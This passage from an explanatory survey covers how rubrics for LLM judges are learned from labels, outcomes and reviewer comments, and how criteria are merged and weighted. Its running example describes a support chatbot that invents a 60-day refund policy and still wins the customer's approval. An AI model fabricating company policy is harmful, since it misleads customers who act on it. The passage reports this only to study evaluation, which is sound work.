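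Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. Some mixed up the criteria or gave positive ratings alongside negative comments, and one set of mostly positive ratings suggested that effort and length had impressed evaluators more than accuracy. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. These individual cases don't show how common the errors are, but if annotators consistently prefer long answers, extraction would turn that preference into a criterion. An annotator who reads the headphone conversation without the company's returns policy at hand will probably mark it good, just as the customer did.

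Some requests leave users unhappy whatever the chatbot does, so with single labels, an answer can be marked bad because the request was hard. Preference pairs control for this difficulty because both answers respond to the same prompt. However, a pair shows only which answer is better, not where the threshold between good and bad should be. If both answers contain an invented returns policy, one is still marked as better.

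The person who chooses between the answers is often not the user, either. Lin and colleagues say this is why their ready-made reward model, which was trained on human preferences, scored poorly. But that model was also far smaller than GPT-4, so its scores are weak evidence against preference labels.

### Outcomes

An outcome such as a refused return doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the conversation, but it is hard to get enough outcomes and link each one to the right piece of work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to carry out a programmer's request. They split 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent reports that it has finished.

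They used two outcomes. One was whether the project accepted, or merged, the pull request, a proposed set of changes to its code. This was known for 6% of segments. It is a crude label, because several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and the user may undo the agent's work or repair it before the merge. The other outcome, known for 4% of segments, was code survival:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment in the final merged version}}{\text{all lines the segment added or changed}}$$

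If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 survive, the result is 0.75. Someone still has to decide whether 0.75 is good.

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues drew up 24 features, much like rubric criteria. Language models proposed the features from successful and unsuccessful examples, and experts merged and refined them. Thirteen describe failings of the agent (such as skipping tests), nine describe the user's follow-up, and two describe technical faults. A language model annotated every segment without access to the outcomes. The researchers then trained a critic, a small model that reads a segment and predicts both its features and its success.

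The best critic reached an AUC of 0.69 for code survival, where 0.5 is chance. A segment counted as a success only if every line survived. When half the lines were enough, the AUC was 0.54, so changing the cut-off alone made a modestly useful critic almost useless. Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merging because the critic for merging reached only 0.58. That gap is weaker evidence for survival than it first appears, because each critic was scored on predicting its own label, and without the 24 features in training the two scored 0.65 and 0.64.

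Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where success means passing automatic tests, scored 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for survival. Passing tests is evidently a poor substitute for what programmers keep. But the benchmark tasks also lacked back-and-forth with a user, so the labels may not be the only reason for the low scores.

Survival does seem to partly reflect code quality. Further training on 3,673 segments whose code survived completely raised a model's score on a standard programming benchmark from 233 to 252 of 500 tasks, while training on the same number of random segments resulted in a score of 231. But code can also survive because nobody has found its bugs yet.

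### Written comments

A language model has to guess what was wrong with an output marked only with a thumbs-down, but a written comment usually explains it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns rubrics from comments that reviewers attached to particular passages, such as "Citation needed!" beside a claim in a research proposal. A language model first drafts a rubric from the comments. Another call to a language model uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and a judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. The model then revises the rubric, using a record of which criteria led to which prediction. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the rubric that performs best on separate validation data.

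Across nine tasks, the average score on held-out documents was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision. Most of the benefit thus came from having a rubric at all. Only two of the tasks used comments by real reviewers, and the gains there were much smaller:

| Average score (0–10) | No rubric | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real comments) | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
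| Essays (real comments) | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| All nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

In the other seven tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was certain to be a rubric to recover. The average gain on those tasks was about 2.4 points. Real reviewers may not have such a consistent list in mind. The proposal task also had only seven training documents and three test documents, and Yoshida and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against human scores.

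Comments have their own bias, because reviewers mostly write about what is wrong. All five criteria in the first draft of the rubric for research proposals describe faults, as do eight of the nine in the revised version. Reviewers also have no reason to mention a requirement that every document meets. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) deals with this by starting from a rubric based on the product's documented requirements. Experts' comments can strengthen the wording of a criterion, but they lead to a new one only where the rubric has a gap.

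### Criteria drift

All of these methods treat the labels as fixed before anyone writes the rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found what they call criteria drift, in which people change their criteria as they grade. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria for a language model's outputs and generates several automatic checks for each criterion. The user edits the criteria and grades some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match the grades.

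Nine people with experience of building products on language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those where most items were. One of these two twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

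This means two identical outputs can have opposite labels because the annotator graded one early and the other late. A language model asked to explain both labels will look for a difference that isn't there. Several participants went back and changed their grades. One recommended looking at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. Their sessions were too short to test this, and nine participants were too few to show how common drift is. A later ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), supports the basic observation. Experts reviewed draft criteria alongside a chatbot's outputs and a judge's scores. They made the criteria more descriptive and found cases where they disagreed with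 the judge.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) found more stable criteria. Its participants scored student essays with Attune, a tool that derives criteria from the essays. They seldom deleted criteria, except some that were redundant or too specific, and treated the rest as a fixed basis for adjusting the scores. Criteria drawn from the essays may leave people with less to discover as they grade. Or people may accept a plausible list they are given, in which case the stability is weak evidence of their own standards.

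*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured how much ratings change when the criteria stay the same. In the study, 63 researchers rated a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that it would reappear. The consistency of the overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 means identical scores. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before the change clearly exceeded the noise. Yet the importance the researchers placed on originality, clarity and six other qualities stayed stable. This is encouraging for learned weights, although the researchers were given the eight qualities and could not add or redefine any.

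Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. That correction is rough because it depends on a single idea per person. A team labelling conversations could measure such changes better, with little extra work, by mixing a few dozen old conversations into each new batch and checking whether they still get the same labels.

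## Getting candidate criteria out of the examples

Once a set of conversations has labels, a language model can propose criteria. Getting proposals is easy because language models can give a plausible explanation for almost any label, including a wrong one. Getting proposals that a judge can use is harder, and finding out whether they are related to the labels is harder still.

### What makes a criterion usable

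A usable criterion contains a single idea, so that one verdict is enough. The judge can decide it from the conversation, it is general enough to come up in other conversations, and it does more than restate the label. Each of these four invented criteria for the support chatbot fails one of the tests:

| Candidate | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The user was happy" | Restates the label | "The user thanks the chatbot" |
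| "Mentions the 60-day refund rule" | Too specific to recur | "States a policy that is not in the company's policy document" |
| "Is polite and gives concrete steps" | Contains two ideas | Two separate criteria |
| "The customer will not have to contact support again" | Depends on later events | "Answers every question the customer asked" |

The criterion "The user was happy" would probably match the labels better than any other candidate, because customers click thumbs-up when they are happy. But the judge would only be guessing the label, and the company would not learn what made customers happy. "The user thanked the chatbot" is also close to the label, but the judge can point to the words where the user said thanks.

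The 60-day rule comes from the headphone conversation in the previous section, where the chatbot invented it and the customer clicked thumbs-up. A language model that doesn't know the company's policies could easily list it as a strength. The repaired version describes a fault, and the judge needs the policy document to apply it. The judge also needs that document for criterion C ("invents a company policy"), which no judge can reliably decide from the conversation alone.

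*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes similar requirements in its prompt. Each rule must stand alone, must allow a pass or fail on a single answer, and must not contain names or numbers from the example unless the user's request calls for them. How general a criterion has to be also depends on whether the rubric covers one prompt or many. Some systems write a new rubric for each prompt, so "has fewer than two paragraphs" is fine if the user asked for that, but it would be useless in a single rubric for all support conversations.

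### Explaining one conversation at a time

The simplest extraction method, used in SPUR, is to give a language model one conversation and its label and ask it to explain the label. The label can be just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the model can take into account how the user reacted.

As with SPUR, the model may pick out features that are just as common in bad conversations. If the support chatbot opened 90 of the 100 conversations in each group with a friendly greeting, the model might still give friendliness as a reason for dozens of the good labels.

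The model also tends to miss omissions. If the chatbot explains how to return a parcel but leaves out the address, the model can't detect the omission from the text alone. It needs information about what a complete answer would contain, which it is least likely to have in a specialised field.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A language model can identify what a bad answer lacks by comparing it with a good one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to write rubrics for a large collection of prompts. The model first copies out the explicit demands in the user's request, such as a word limit, as "hard rules". It then lists concrete differences between the preferred and the rejected answer. Finally, it turns each difference into a general "principle" that leaves out names, facts and events. For example, one difference may be that the better answer correctly calls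 Zeus a myth, but the finished rubric is allowed to contain only the general quality behind this, presumably accuracy.

A filter then checks whether the rubric is consistent with the labels. A judge reads the rubric and picks the better answer in each pair. The rubric stays if

$$\frac{\text{pairs where the judge agrees with the label}}{\text{all pairs for that prompt}} \geq 0.5$$

and Liu, Xu and colleagues also drop any individual pair that the judge gets wrong.

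This filter is easy to pass. Many prompts have only one pair, and a judge that ignored the rubric and guessed at random would pass half of those rubrics. Four ranked answers make six pairs, and if each verdict were a separate coin flip, 66% of rubrics would pass. A real judge does better than chance even without a rubric. *OpenRubrics* lists Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge in its appendix, and that model averaged 64.9% on ten tests with no rubric and 71.3% with one. A useless rubric would therefore pass about as often as the judge is right by itself. The filter can remove rubrics that mislead the judge, but not unnecessary ones.

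Liu, Xu and colleagues then trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to judge using those rubrics. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% on the same ten tests. The untrained model scored 57.7% doing both jobs, and the best reward model of similar size scored 61.7%. The improvement is large, but training changed both the rubrics and the judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the contrast.

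One of their examples is a request for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models preferred a longer answer that broke the limit, while the rubric-based judge caught the violation. The rubric's hard rule about length comes straight from the request, so a model could have written it without seeing any labelled answers. The principles in the same rubric, such as keeping a consistent tone and using original expressions, would suit almost any piece of creative writing. Banning specific details from the criteria prevents ones like the 60-day rule, but it can also turn "invents a company policy" into "is accurate", which gives the judge much less specific guidance.

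Liu, Yan and colleagues suspected that rubrics written in a single step contain many unnecessary criteria. They randomly deleted a few criteria from the rubrics in existing training data and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

In CDRRM, a large language model examines each answer separately before writing any criteria. It picks the relevant dimensions from a list of eight, such as factual accuracy and conciseness, and decides whether the answer passes, partly passes or fails on each. For every finding, it must quote the supporting passage and name the relevant part of the request. A second prompt gives the model the findings for both answers, and the model writes as few criteria as it needs to tell the answers apart. A judge must then recover the label using those criteria, as in *OpenRubrics*.

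The separate examination improved accuracy. With the same 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, accuracy averaged 76.4% across three benchmarks without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with the full method. The biggest gain was on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors and ignore attractive formatting. One-step rubrics scored 75.0% on it and the full method scored 86.1%.

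However, the rubric writer in CDRRM sees both answers even when it is tested on new pairs, so it can write a rule that settles that particular pair. For a geometry problem, one of its hard rules is to arrive at 1 + √2, the correct answer. This rule breaks the ban on details from the example and could not help with another problem. The 85.8% is good evidence that a careful comparison helps a judge choose between two answers, but weak evidence that the criteria would work on a new conversation with only one answer.

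Comparing the two answers in a pair also turns up differences that have little to do with which one was preferred. *PReMISE* (2026) notes that the answers in many pairs may differ in length, even though the longer one is preferred in only about half of those pairs. It scores both answers in each pair on the criterion and drops the criterion if the preferred answer doesn't score higher often enough. Comparison also can't reveal a fault that both answers share.

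For a support chatbot, the bigger obstacle is that each customer sees only one answer. The company could pair a good and a bad conversation about the same question, but the customers would also differ in patience and mood. It could also generate a second answer and have someone compare the two, but it would lose the customer's own reaction.

### Proposing, checking and revising

A check can also guide the writing of a rubric. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Auto-Rubric that does this. A language model reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and writes a rubric to explain the preference. A judge then uses the rubric to pick the better answer. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the rubric and the judge tries again, with up to ten revisions. The resulting rubrics go into a candidate pool, which the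 system later compresses.

Xie and colleagues compared this loop with a single attempt and with revision that never used the label to check the result. They tested the final rubrics on two benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better answer, with the same 32-billion-parameter judge throughout:

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| One pass | 79.84 | 86.07 |
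| Revision without checking | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Revision with checking | 82.27 | 88.11 |

On RewardBench 2, a single pass gained 4.3 of the full method's 6.7 points, and checking added only 0.29 points to plain revision. When Xie and colleagues reran the full method five times on different preference pairs, its RewardBench 2 score had a standard deviation of 0.35, so the 0.29 gain could easily be chance. On RM-Bench, where the standard deviation was 0.22, checking added 2.3 points and almost nothing else helped. Checking therefore seems worthwhile, but its value depends heavily on the benchmark.

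On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, a judge using each rubric recovered the label of the pair that rubric was written from 86.1% of the time at first and 95.8% after revision. These figures are training accuracy, because the model saw the pair and its label when it wrote the rubric and kept revising while the judge's answer was wrong.

Repeated attempts raise the pass rate even if the revisions achieve nothing. If a worthless rubric has a chance $p$ of passing one check, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in $k$ attempts is

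$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$, that is 88% after three attempts and 99.9% after ten. Real revisions are not independent coin flips, but a high pass rate after several attempts is still weak evidence.

The final rubric, which had five broad dimensions, did much worse on held-out pairs when the judge used one dimension at a time. When the judge favoured one answer on a dimension, it was the preferred answer only 59% to 68% of the time. Some of the drop from 95.8% is expected, because a single dimension covers only part of what makes an answer good. But these figures are a better guide to how useful a criterion can be for a new conversation.

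*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to generated images and discards any rubric that still fails after a fixed number of revisions. The paper describes the check as a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors, which is about right. A rubric that says "prefer the answer with more exclamation marks" would pass if the better answer happened to have more of them, and it might also pass if the judge ignored the rubric and chose the better answer for other reasons.

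*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) offers a way to separate a criterion's effect from the judge's own knowledge. The method starts from a given criterion and creates preference pairs for it. One judge scores the answers with the criterion and another scores them without it, which helps to show whether the criterion explains why one answer beats the other. A company could run a similar comparison on its labelled conversations. If the judge gets 140 of 200 labels right without a criterion and 141 with it, the criterion has added almost nothing to the judge's accuracy.

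### Inverse Constitutional AI

Instead of checking a criterion on the pair it came from, a system can test it on all the pairs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, took this approach. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from a set of judgements to a list that would reproduce them. In their notation, they look for

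$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

where $c$ is the list, $p_o$ are the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ are the preferences that model $M$ expresses when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles, usually five. No one can search all possible lists, so the method approximates this in five steps:

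1. A language model reads one pair and its label and proposes rules of at most ten words, such as "select the more polite output". It does this with two prompts, one of which asks for bad qualities, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule.
2. A clustering program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The program picks one rule at random from each group.
4. The language model goes through the training pairs and notes, for each rule, whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
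5. The program drops rules that do not help to recover the labels, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top ones.

A model then uses the finished list to judge pairs of answers, and Findeis and colleagues measured how many of the original labels it reproduced. They used three small invented data sets and AlpacaEval, a collection of human preferences. They also reversed the labels in some of the data, so that the worse answer counted as preferred.

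| Labels reconstructed (%) | No principles | Learned principles |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: neutral tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Invented: conventional, such as polite over impolite | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Invented: conventional, reversed | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9 | 66.4 |

The invented sets had 30 pairs each, and the test used the same pairs the lists were extracted from, so those high figures are training accuracy too. The AlpacaEval figures are more informative because the lists came from 65 pairs and the test used 65 different ones.

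GPT-4o reconstructed the original AlpacaEval labels slightly less accurately with the principles than without them. Its judgments already matched most of the annotators' preferences, and the five short principles probably made it give less weight to other qualities of a good answer. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a list of principles is good when the judge would have agreed with the labels anyway.

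The reversed labels are a harder test because the judge has to pick answers it would usually reject. The principles raised agreement from 26.9% to 66.4%, but taking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice would have scored 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles in favour of bad answers may be enough to make the model reverse its usual choices. The list may therefore have conveyed little more than an instruction to choose the worse answer.

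The result also depends on which model is the judge, so a criterion that one model can apply may be no use to another. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 39.5%, which is worse than guessing, with lists that GPT-4o had written for the reversed labels. Claude 3 Opus reached 58.9% with the best of these lists.

Testing the rules mattered more than any other part of the method. When Findeis and colleagues replaced steps 4 and 5 with a random choice of rules, agreement fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the neutral set and from 66.4% to 40.8% on reversed AlpacaEval. Showing the model five pairs at once during extraction raised agreement to 72.1% on reversed AlpacaEval but lowered it from 84.4% to 69.4% on the reversed invented set.

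Xie and colleagues describe this method as often lacking verification, which is unfair given its fourth step. They also ran it on their own benchmarks. On average across four of them, Auto-Rubric scored 0.15 to 3.1 points higher than this method with five of six judges, and 1 point lower with the sixth. Auto-Rubric's check on each source pair may well help, but it has no large and consistent advantage over testing each rule on the whole training set.

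### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Very different lists can fit the same kind of labels about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Findeis and colleagues ran the AlpacaEval experiment six times with different random samples and published the lists with the best, median and worst scores. The best list favoured redundant information, detail, critical thinking, consistent category names and practical examples. The worst favoured a neutral tone, correct spelling, a sense of personal experience, critical thinking and consistent formatting. Only critical thinking appears in both. The best list reconstructed 47 of 65 labels and the worst 41, a difference that chance could easily produce.

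Annotators probably did not want redundant information. Findeis and colleagues later tested an almost identical rule on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs. It applied to about 47 of them and agreed with the annotators in only 45% of those cases. This test used a smaller model as the judge, and 47 pairs are few, but the rule seems to have reached the top of the best list by chance in the original sample.

Other rules hold up better but are still ambiguous. A preference for numbered lists matched the AlpacaEval labels in 73% of the pairs where it applied. Annotators may like numbered lists, or answers with numbered lists may tend to be more thorough, and the labels fit both explanations. Findeis and colleagues therefore claim only that certain principles reproduce the annotators' choices, not that the annotators had those principles in mind.

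Even when the real reason is known, extraction can get it slightly wrong. One rule behind the neutral set was to prefer lemon ice cream over raspberry. The best list for that set names lemon, but the worst has "a tangy treat for refreshment" instead. As long as lemon is the only tangy flavour in the data, both criteria favour the same answers, but only the second would also favour an answer that recommended grapefruit.

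If the support company only wants to estimate how many of next week's conversations are good, "uses a numbered list" could work nearly as well as "gives concrete steps", provided the two keep occurring together. The difference matters a great deal if the company wants to improve its chatbot, because developers who took the first criterion literally would put a numbered list in every answer, which would raise scores without helping customers. To tell the two apart, the company could look for answers that give clear steps in plain paragraphs and for numbered lists that contain no real instructions. The labels on those conversations would show whether customers care about the steps or the numbering.

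A list of criteria may miss some of what drives a label. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares a model given only the scores on written criteria with a model trained on the text itself. If the text model predicts held-out labels clearly better, the text contains something relevant that the criteria miss. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that, in several real data sets, a large part of the variation in evaluators' judgements could not be explained by any function of the criteria scores. This unexplained variation may come partly from qualities nobody had put into words and partly from evaluators who would have judged the same work differently on another day.

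## Merging near-duplicates and choosing which criteria to keep

Extraction produces more criteria than is practical for a judge to apply. At three reasons per conversation, the 200 support conversations could yield 600 criteria, and checking every criterion against every conversation would take 120,000 calls to the judge. Many of the 600 would be near-duplicates. Reading the criteria is often enough to spot these, but deciding which of the rest to keep requires the judge's verdicts on actual conversations, and usually labels too.

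### Wording, meaning and verdicts

Two criteria can share their wording, their meaning or their pattern of verdicts, and a pair can match in one of these ways without matching in the others:

| Pair of criteria | Wording | Meaning | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gives concrete steps" / "Gives no concrete steps" | Almost the same | Opposite | Always opposite |
| "Is concise" / "Avoids unnecessary detail" | Different | Almost the same | Nearly always the same |
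| "Gives concrete steps" / "Uses a numbered list" | Different | Different | Often the same |

A program that counts shared words would flag the two statements about steps but miss the two about conciseness. The statements about steps do belong together, because a rubric that adds a point for giving steps and subtracts one for not giving them counts the same quality twice.

A language model can compare meanings instead. *CriterAlign* (2026), which concerns judging code, includes a prompt for matching criteria "on meaning, not wording". Under this prompt, a new criterion is redundant if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, so that applying both would hardly change the scores. There is no way to measure that percentage, and the model sees only the criteria, so it has to guess how they would affect the scores. A narrower version of an existing criterion also counts as redundant.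 That could be a mistake if the existing criterion were "invents a company policy" and the new one were "invents a refund period", because the new one is much easier for a judge to check.

Comparing the wording of "gives concrete steps" and "uses a numbered list" won't reveal that the two criteria usually get the same verdict. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to two blood tests, CRP and ESR, that both rise with inflammation. A doctor who sees both raised shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

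The verdicts of two useful criteria will agree to some extent because both criteria hold more often in good conversations. Even if criteria A ("solves the stated problem") and B ("gives concrete steps") were unrelated within the good group and within the bad group, their correlation over all 200 conversations would be 0.20. A team looking for duplicates should therefore compare verdicts within each group separately.

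### The effect of counting something twice

Suppose the support rubric contains A, B and a duplicate of B ("tells the customer what to do next"), and each adds one point. A conversation with steps but no solution scores 2, and one with a solution but no steps scores 1. With a threshold between 1 and 2, the rubric labels a conversation good whenever B holds, so A no longer affects any label. This rubric gets 140 of the 200 labels right (70%), while A alone gets 150 (75%).

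*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Shen and colleagues work out how overlap limits what extra criteria can add. They derive an upper bound on the probability that a rubric picks the worse of two answers. In slightly simplified form, it is

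$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

where $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ describes how strongly each criterion leans towards the right answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how large the criteria's errors are and how far they go together. A larger fraction means a lower bound on errors. For $m$ equally good criteria with equal weights, whose errors all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the fraction is proportional to

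$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten criteria with unrelated errors count as ten independent criteria, but if their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.8. Adding more criteria with the same correlation can never raise that number above 2, so twenty of them still count as fewer than two independent criteria, although the judge has to check all twenty.

Shen and colleagues give less weight to criteria whose verdicts are strongly correlated. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, and from 71.2% to 73.7% on a collection of human preferences. The JudgeBench gain is only about 12 of 350 pairs, but the other collection has about 10,200 pairs, so its gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. When they let the search for new criteria run longer, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 66.3% with equal weights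 but stayed at 73.1% with the adjusted ones. One would expect this if the later criteria mostly repeated earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues independently tested the same adjustment with fixed rubrics on six benchmarks. It beat equal weights on all six, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, so double counting seems to hurt rubrics of this kind modestly.

Some overlap may also be deliberate. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each medical question. In one version, the model also saw rubrics that physicians had written for similar questions. These examples reduced the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria with no counterpart in theirs from 56% to 42%. But they also made the criteria more repetitive. Dhole measured this as

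$$\text{Redundancy@}\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of criteria with similarity above } \tau}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria in the rubric, so the denominator is the number of possible pairs. Redundancy rose from 48.5% to 66.3% with $\tau = 0.1$, and from 12.6% to 17.0% with $\tau = 0.2$. Both thresholds are low for a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are useful for comparing the two versions, but they don't mean that two thirds of the criteria were duplicates.

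One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The generated rubric gave 10 points for advising a transfer if complications arose and 10 for saying that complications require rapid escalation to a better-equipped facility. It deducted 10 for failing to stress the transfer. An answer that didn't mention a transfer could therefore score 30 points lower, out of a maximum of 57.

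The physicians' own rubric for this question also repeats itself. Out of a maximum of 75 points, it has two criteria worth 10 points each about arranging a transfer and a 10-point penalty for not advising one. The physicians may well have repeated themselves because a transfer could save the patient's life. A team that merges such criteria should give the remaining one a suitably large weight.

Dhole recommends merging criteria by meaning after they are written. But even without that step, scores from the more repetitive rubrics had a rank correlation of up to 0.545 with scores from the physicians' rubrics, compared with 0.426 for rubrics written without examples. Missing an important criterion probably does more harm than including it twice.

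### Merging by rewriting

The simplest way to merge criteria is to have a language model rewrite the list, as SPUR does after each batch of reasons. This handles paraphrases well but leaves no record of which criteria the model combined or why it dropped others.

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which rates chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, uses a separate prompt to rewrite three complete drafts of a scoring guide as one. To write each draft, a language model reads three examples from the high end of a quality and three from the low end. The system finds these examples through patterns in a language model's internal activations, so it needs no labels at this stage.

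That prompt requires keeping features found in several drafts and recommends dropping one-sided descriptions. Repetition is reasonable evidence here because drafts based on different conversations are less likely to share a feature that appeared in the examples by chance. Teams that merge 40 near-identical criteria into one would benefit from recording that count, even if the final rubric doesn't use it.

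The prompt also requires the model to replace subject-specific details with general statements. In the prompt's example, "Python code execution error" becomes "Output contains factual errors or is non-executable". The new version applies to more conversations, but it combines two faults, and an answer can easily have one without the other.

Sun and colleagues compared a guide produced this way with the original human-written one for HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers. They measured agreement with the human ratings by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like κ, corrects for chance. Their system reached 0.67 with the fused guide and 0.70 with the original. An ordinary judge, Qwen3-Max, reached 0.22 with the fused guide and 0.15 with the original. The figures for the original guide match the paper's results for verbosity, so the test probably covers that quality alone. The test evaluates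 the whole process of writing a guide from examples, so it can't show whether fusing three drafts is better than using one.

In the finished system, the guide mainly gives human experts a common standard. They used it to rate 700 real conversations, and a regression then learned to predict their ratings from a language model's activations, so no judge has to write out a verdict. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the predictions agreed with the experts at 0.80, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3-Max as a judge. An 8-billion-parameter version matched Qwen3-Max and cost about $4 per 100,000 conversations instead of $124.

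### Merging with embeddings

A program can also merge criteria by comparing their embeddings, since texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Inverse Constitutional AI groups the criteria into clusters this way and keeps one at random from each. Someone has to choose the number of clusters, and the random choice may keep the worst-worded criterion in a cluster.

Xie and colleagues object that clustering aims at compact groups, while a rubric needs criteria that together cover as much ground as possible. Auto-Rubric therefore uses a measure from information theory called the coding rate:

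$$\mathcal{C}(E_R, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E_R^\top E_R\right)$$

$R$ is the set of criteria, and $|R|$ is the number of criteria in it. Each column of $E_R$ is the embedding of one criterion, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If the embeddings have length 1, the entries of $E_R^\top E_R$ are the similarities between criteria, from 1 for identical embeddings to 0 for unrelated ones. The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more different directions.

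For a single criterion, the formula gives ½ ln(1 + 4) = 0.805. For two criteria with similarity $c$, it simplifies to ½ ln(9 − 4$c$²):

| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.805 |
| With an exact duplicate ($c$ = 1) | 0.805 |
| With a close paraphrase ($c$ = 0.9) | 0.875 |
| With a related criterion ($c$ = 0.5) | 1.040 |
| With an unrelated criterion ($c$ = 0) | 1.099 |

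Adding an exact duplicate to a single criterion leaves the rate unchanged, but adding one to a larger set lowers the rate because the formula divides by the number of criteria. For the unrelated pair, duplicating either criterion lowers the rate from 1.099 to 1.073.

Auto-Rubric processes ten preference pairs at a time. It adds the new criteria to the pool, then builds a set by repeatedly choosing the criterion that raises the coding rate most. It stops after two consecutive batches with almost no gain. In the main experiment this happened after 70 pairs, when the set contained about 60 criteria. A language model then grouped these into five broad dimensions, each with several specific checks. This grouping raised accuracy by 1.13 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.70 on RM-Bench compared with a flat list.

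Xie and colleagues conclude from the early stop that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. The stop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the coding rate would flatten even if every criterion were new. With a tolerance of 0.5, the rate can never exceed 2, however many criteria there are. A second unrelated criterion adds 0.294, but a sixty-first would add only 0.001. The gain did fall below zero in the sixth batch, which requires some real overlap between criteria, but that could also mean that the language model had run out of new criteria to propose.

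The coding rate also doesn't measure whether a criterion is good. A rule about the 60-day refund policy would have an unusual embedding, so the method might well choose it early. Auto-Rubric partly guards against this by first checking each rubric on the preference pair it came from.

Choosing criteria by coding rate beat choosing them at random by 3.16 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.31 points on RM-Bench. These gains are several times the variation between runs of the full method, although runs with random selection would probably vary more. Random selection is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show whether coding rate beats clustering or a language model that deletes duplicates.

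Another check is to remove part of the finished rubric and see what happens to its accuracy:

$$\text{Contribution}(r) = \text{Accuracy}(R) - \text{Accuracy}(R \text{ without } r)$$

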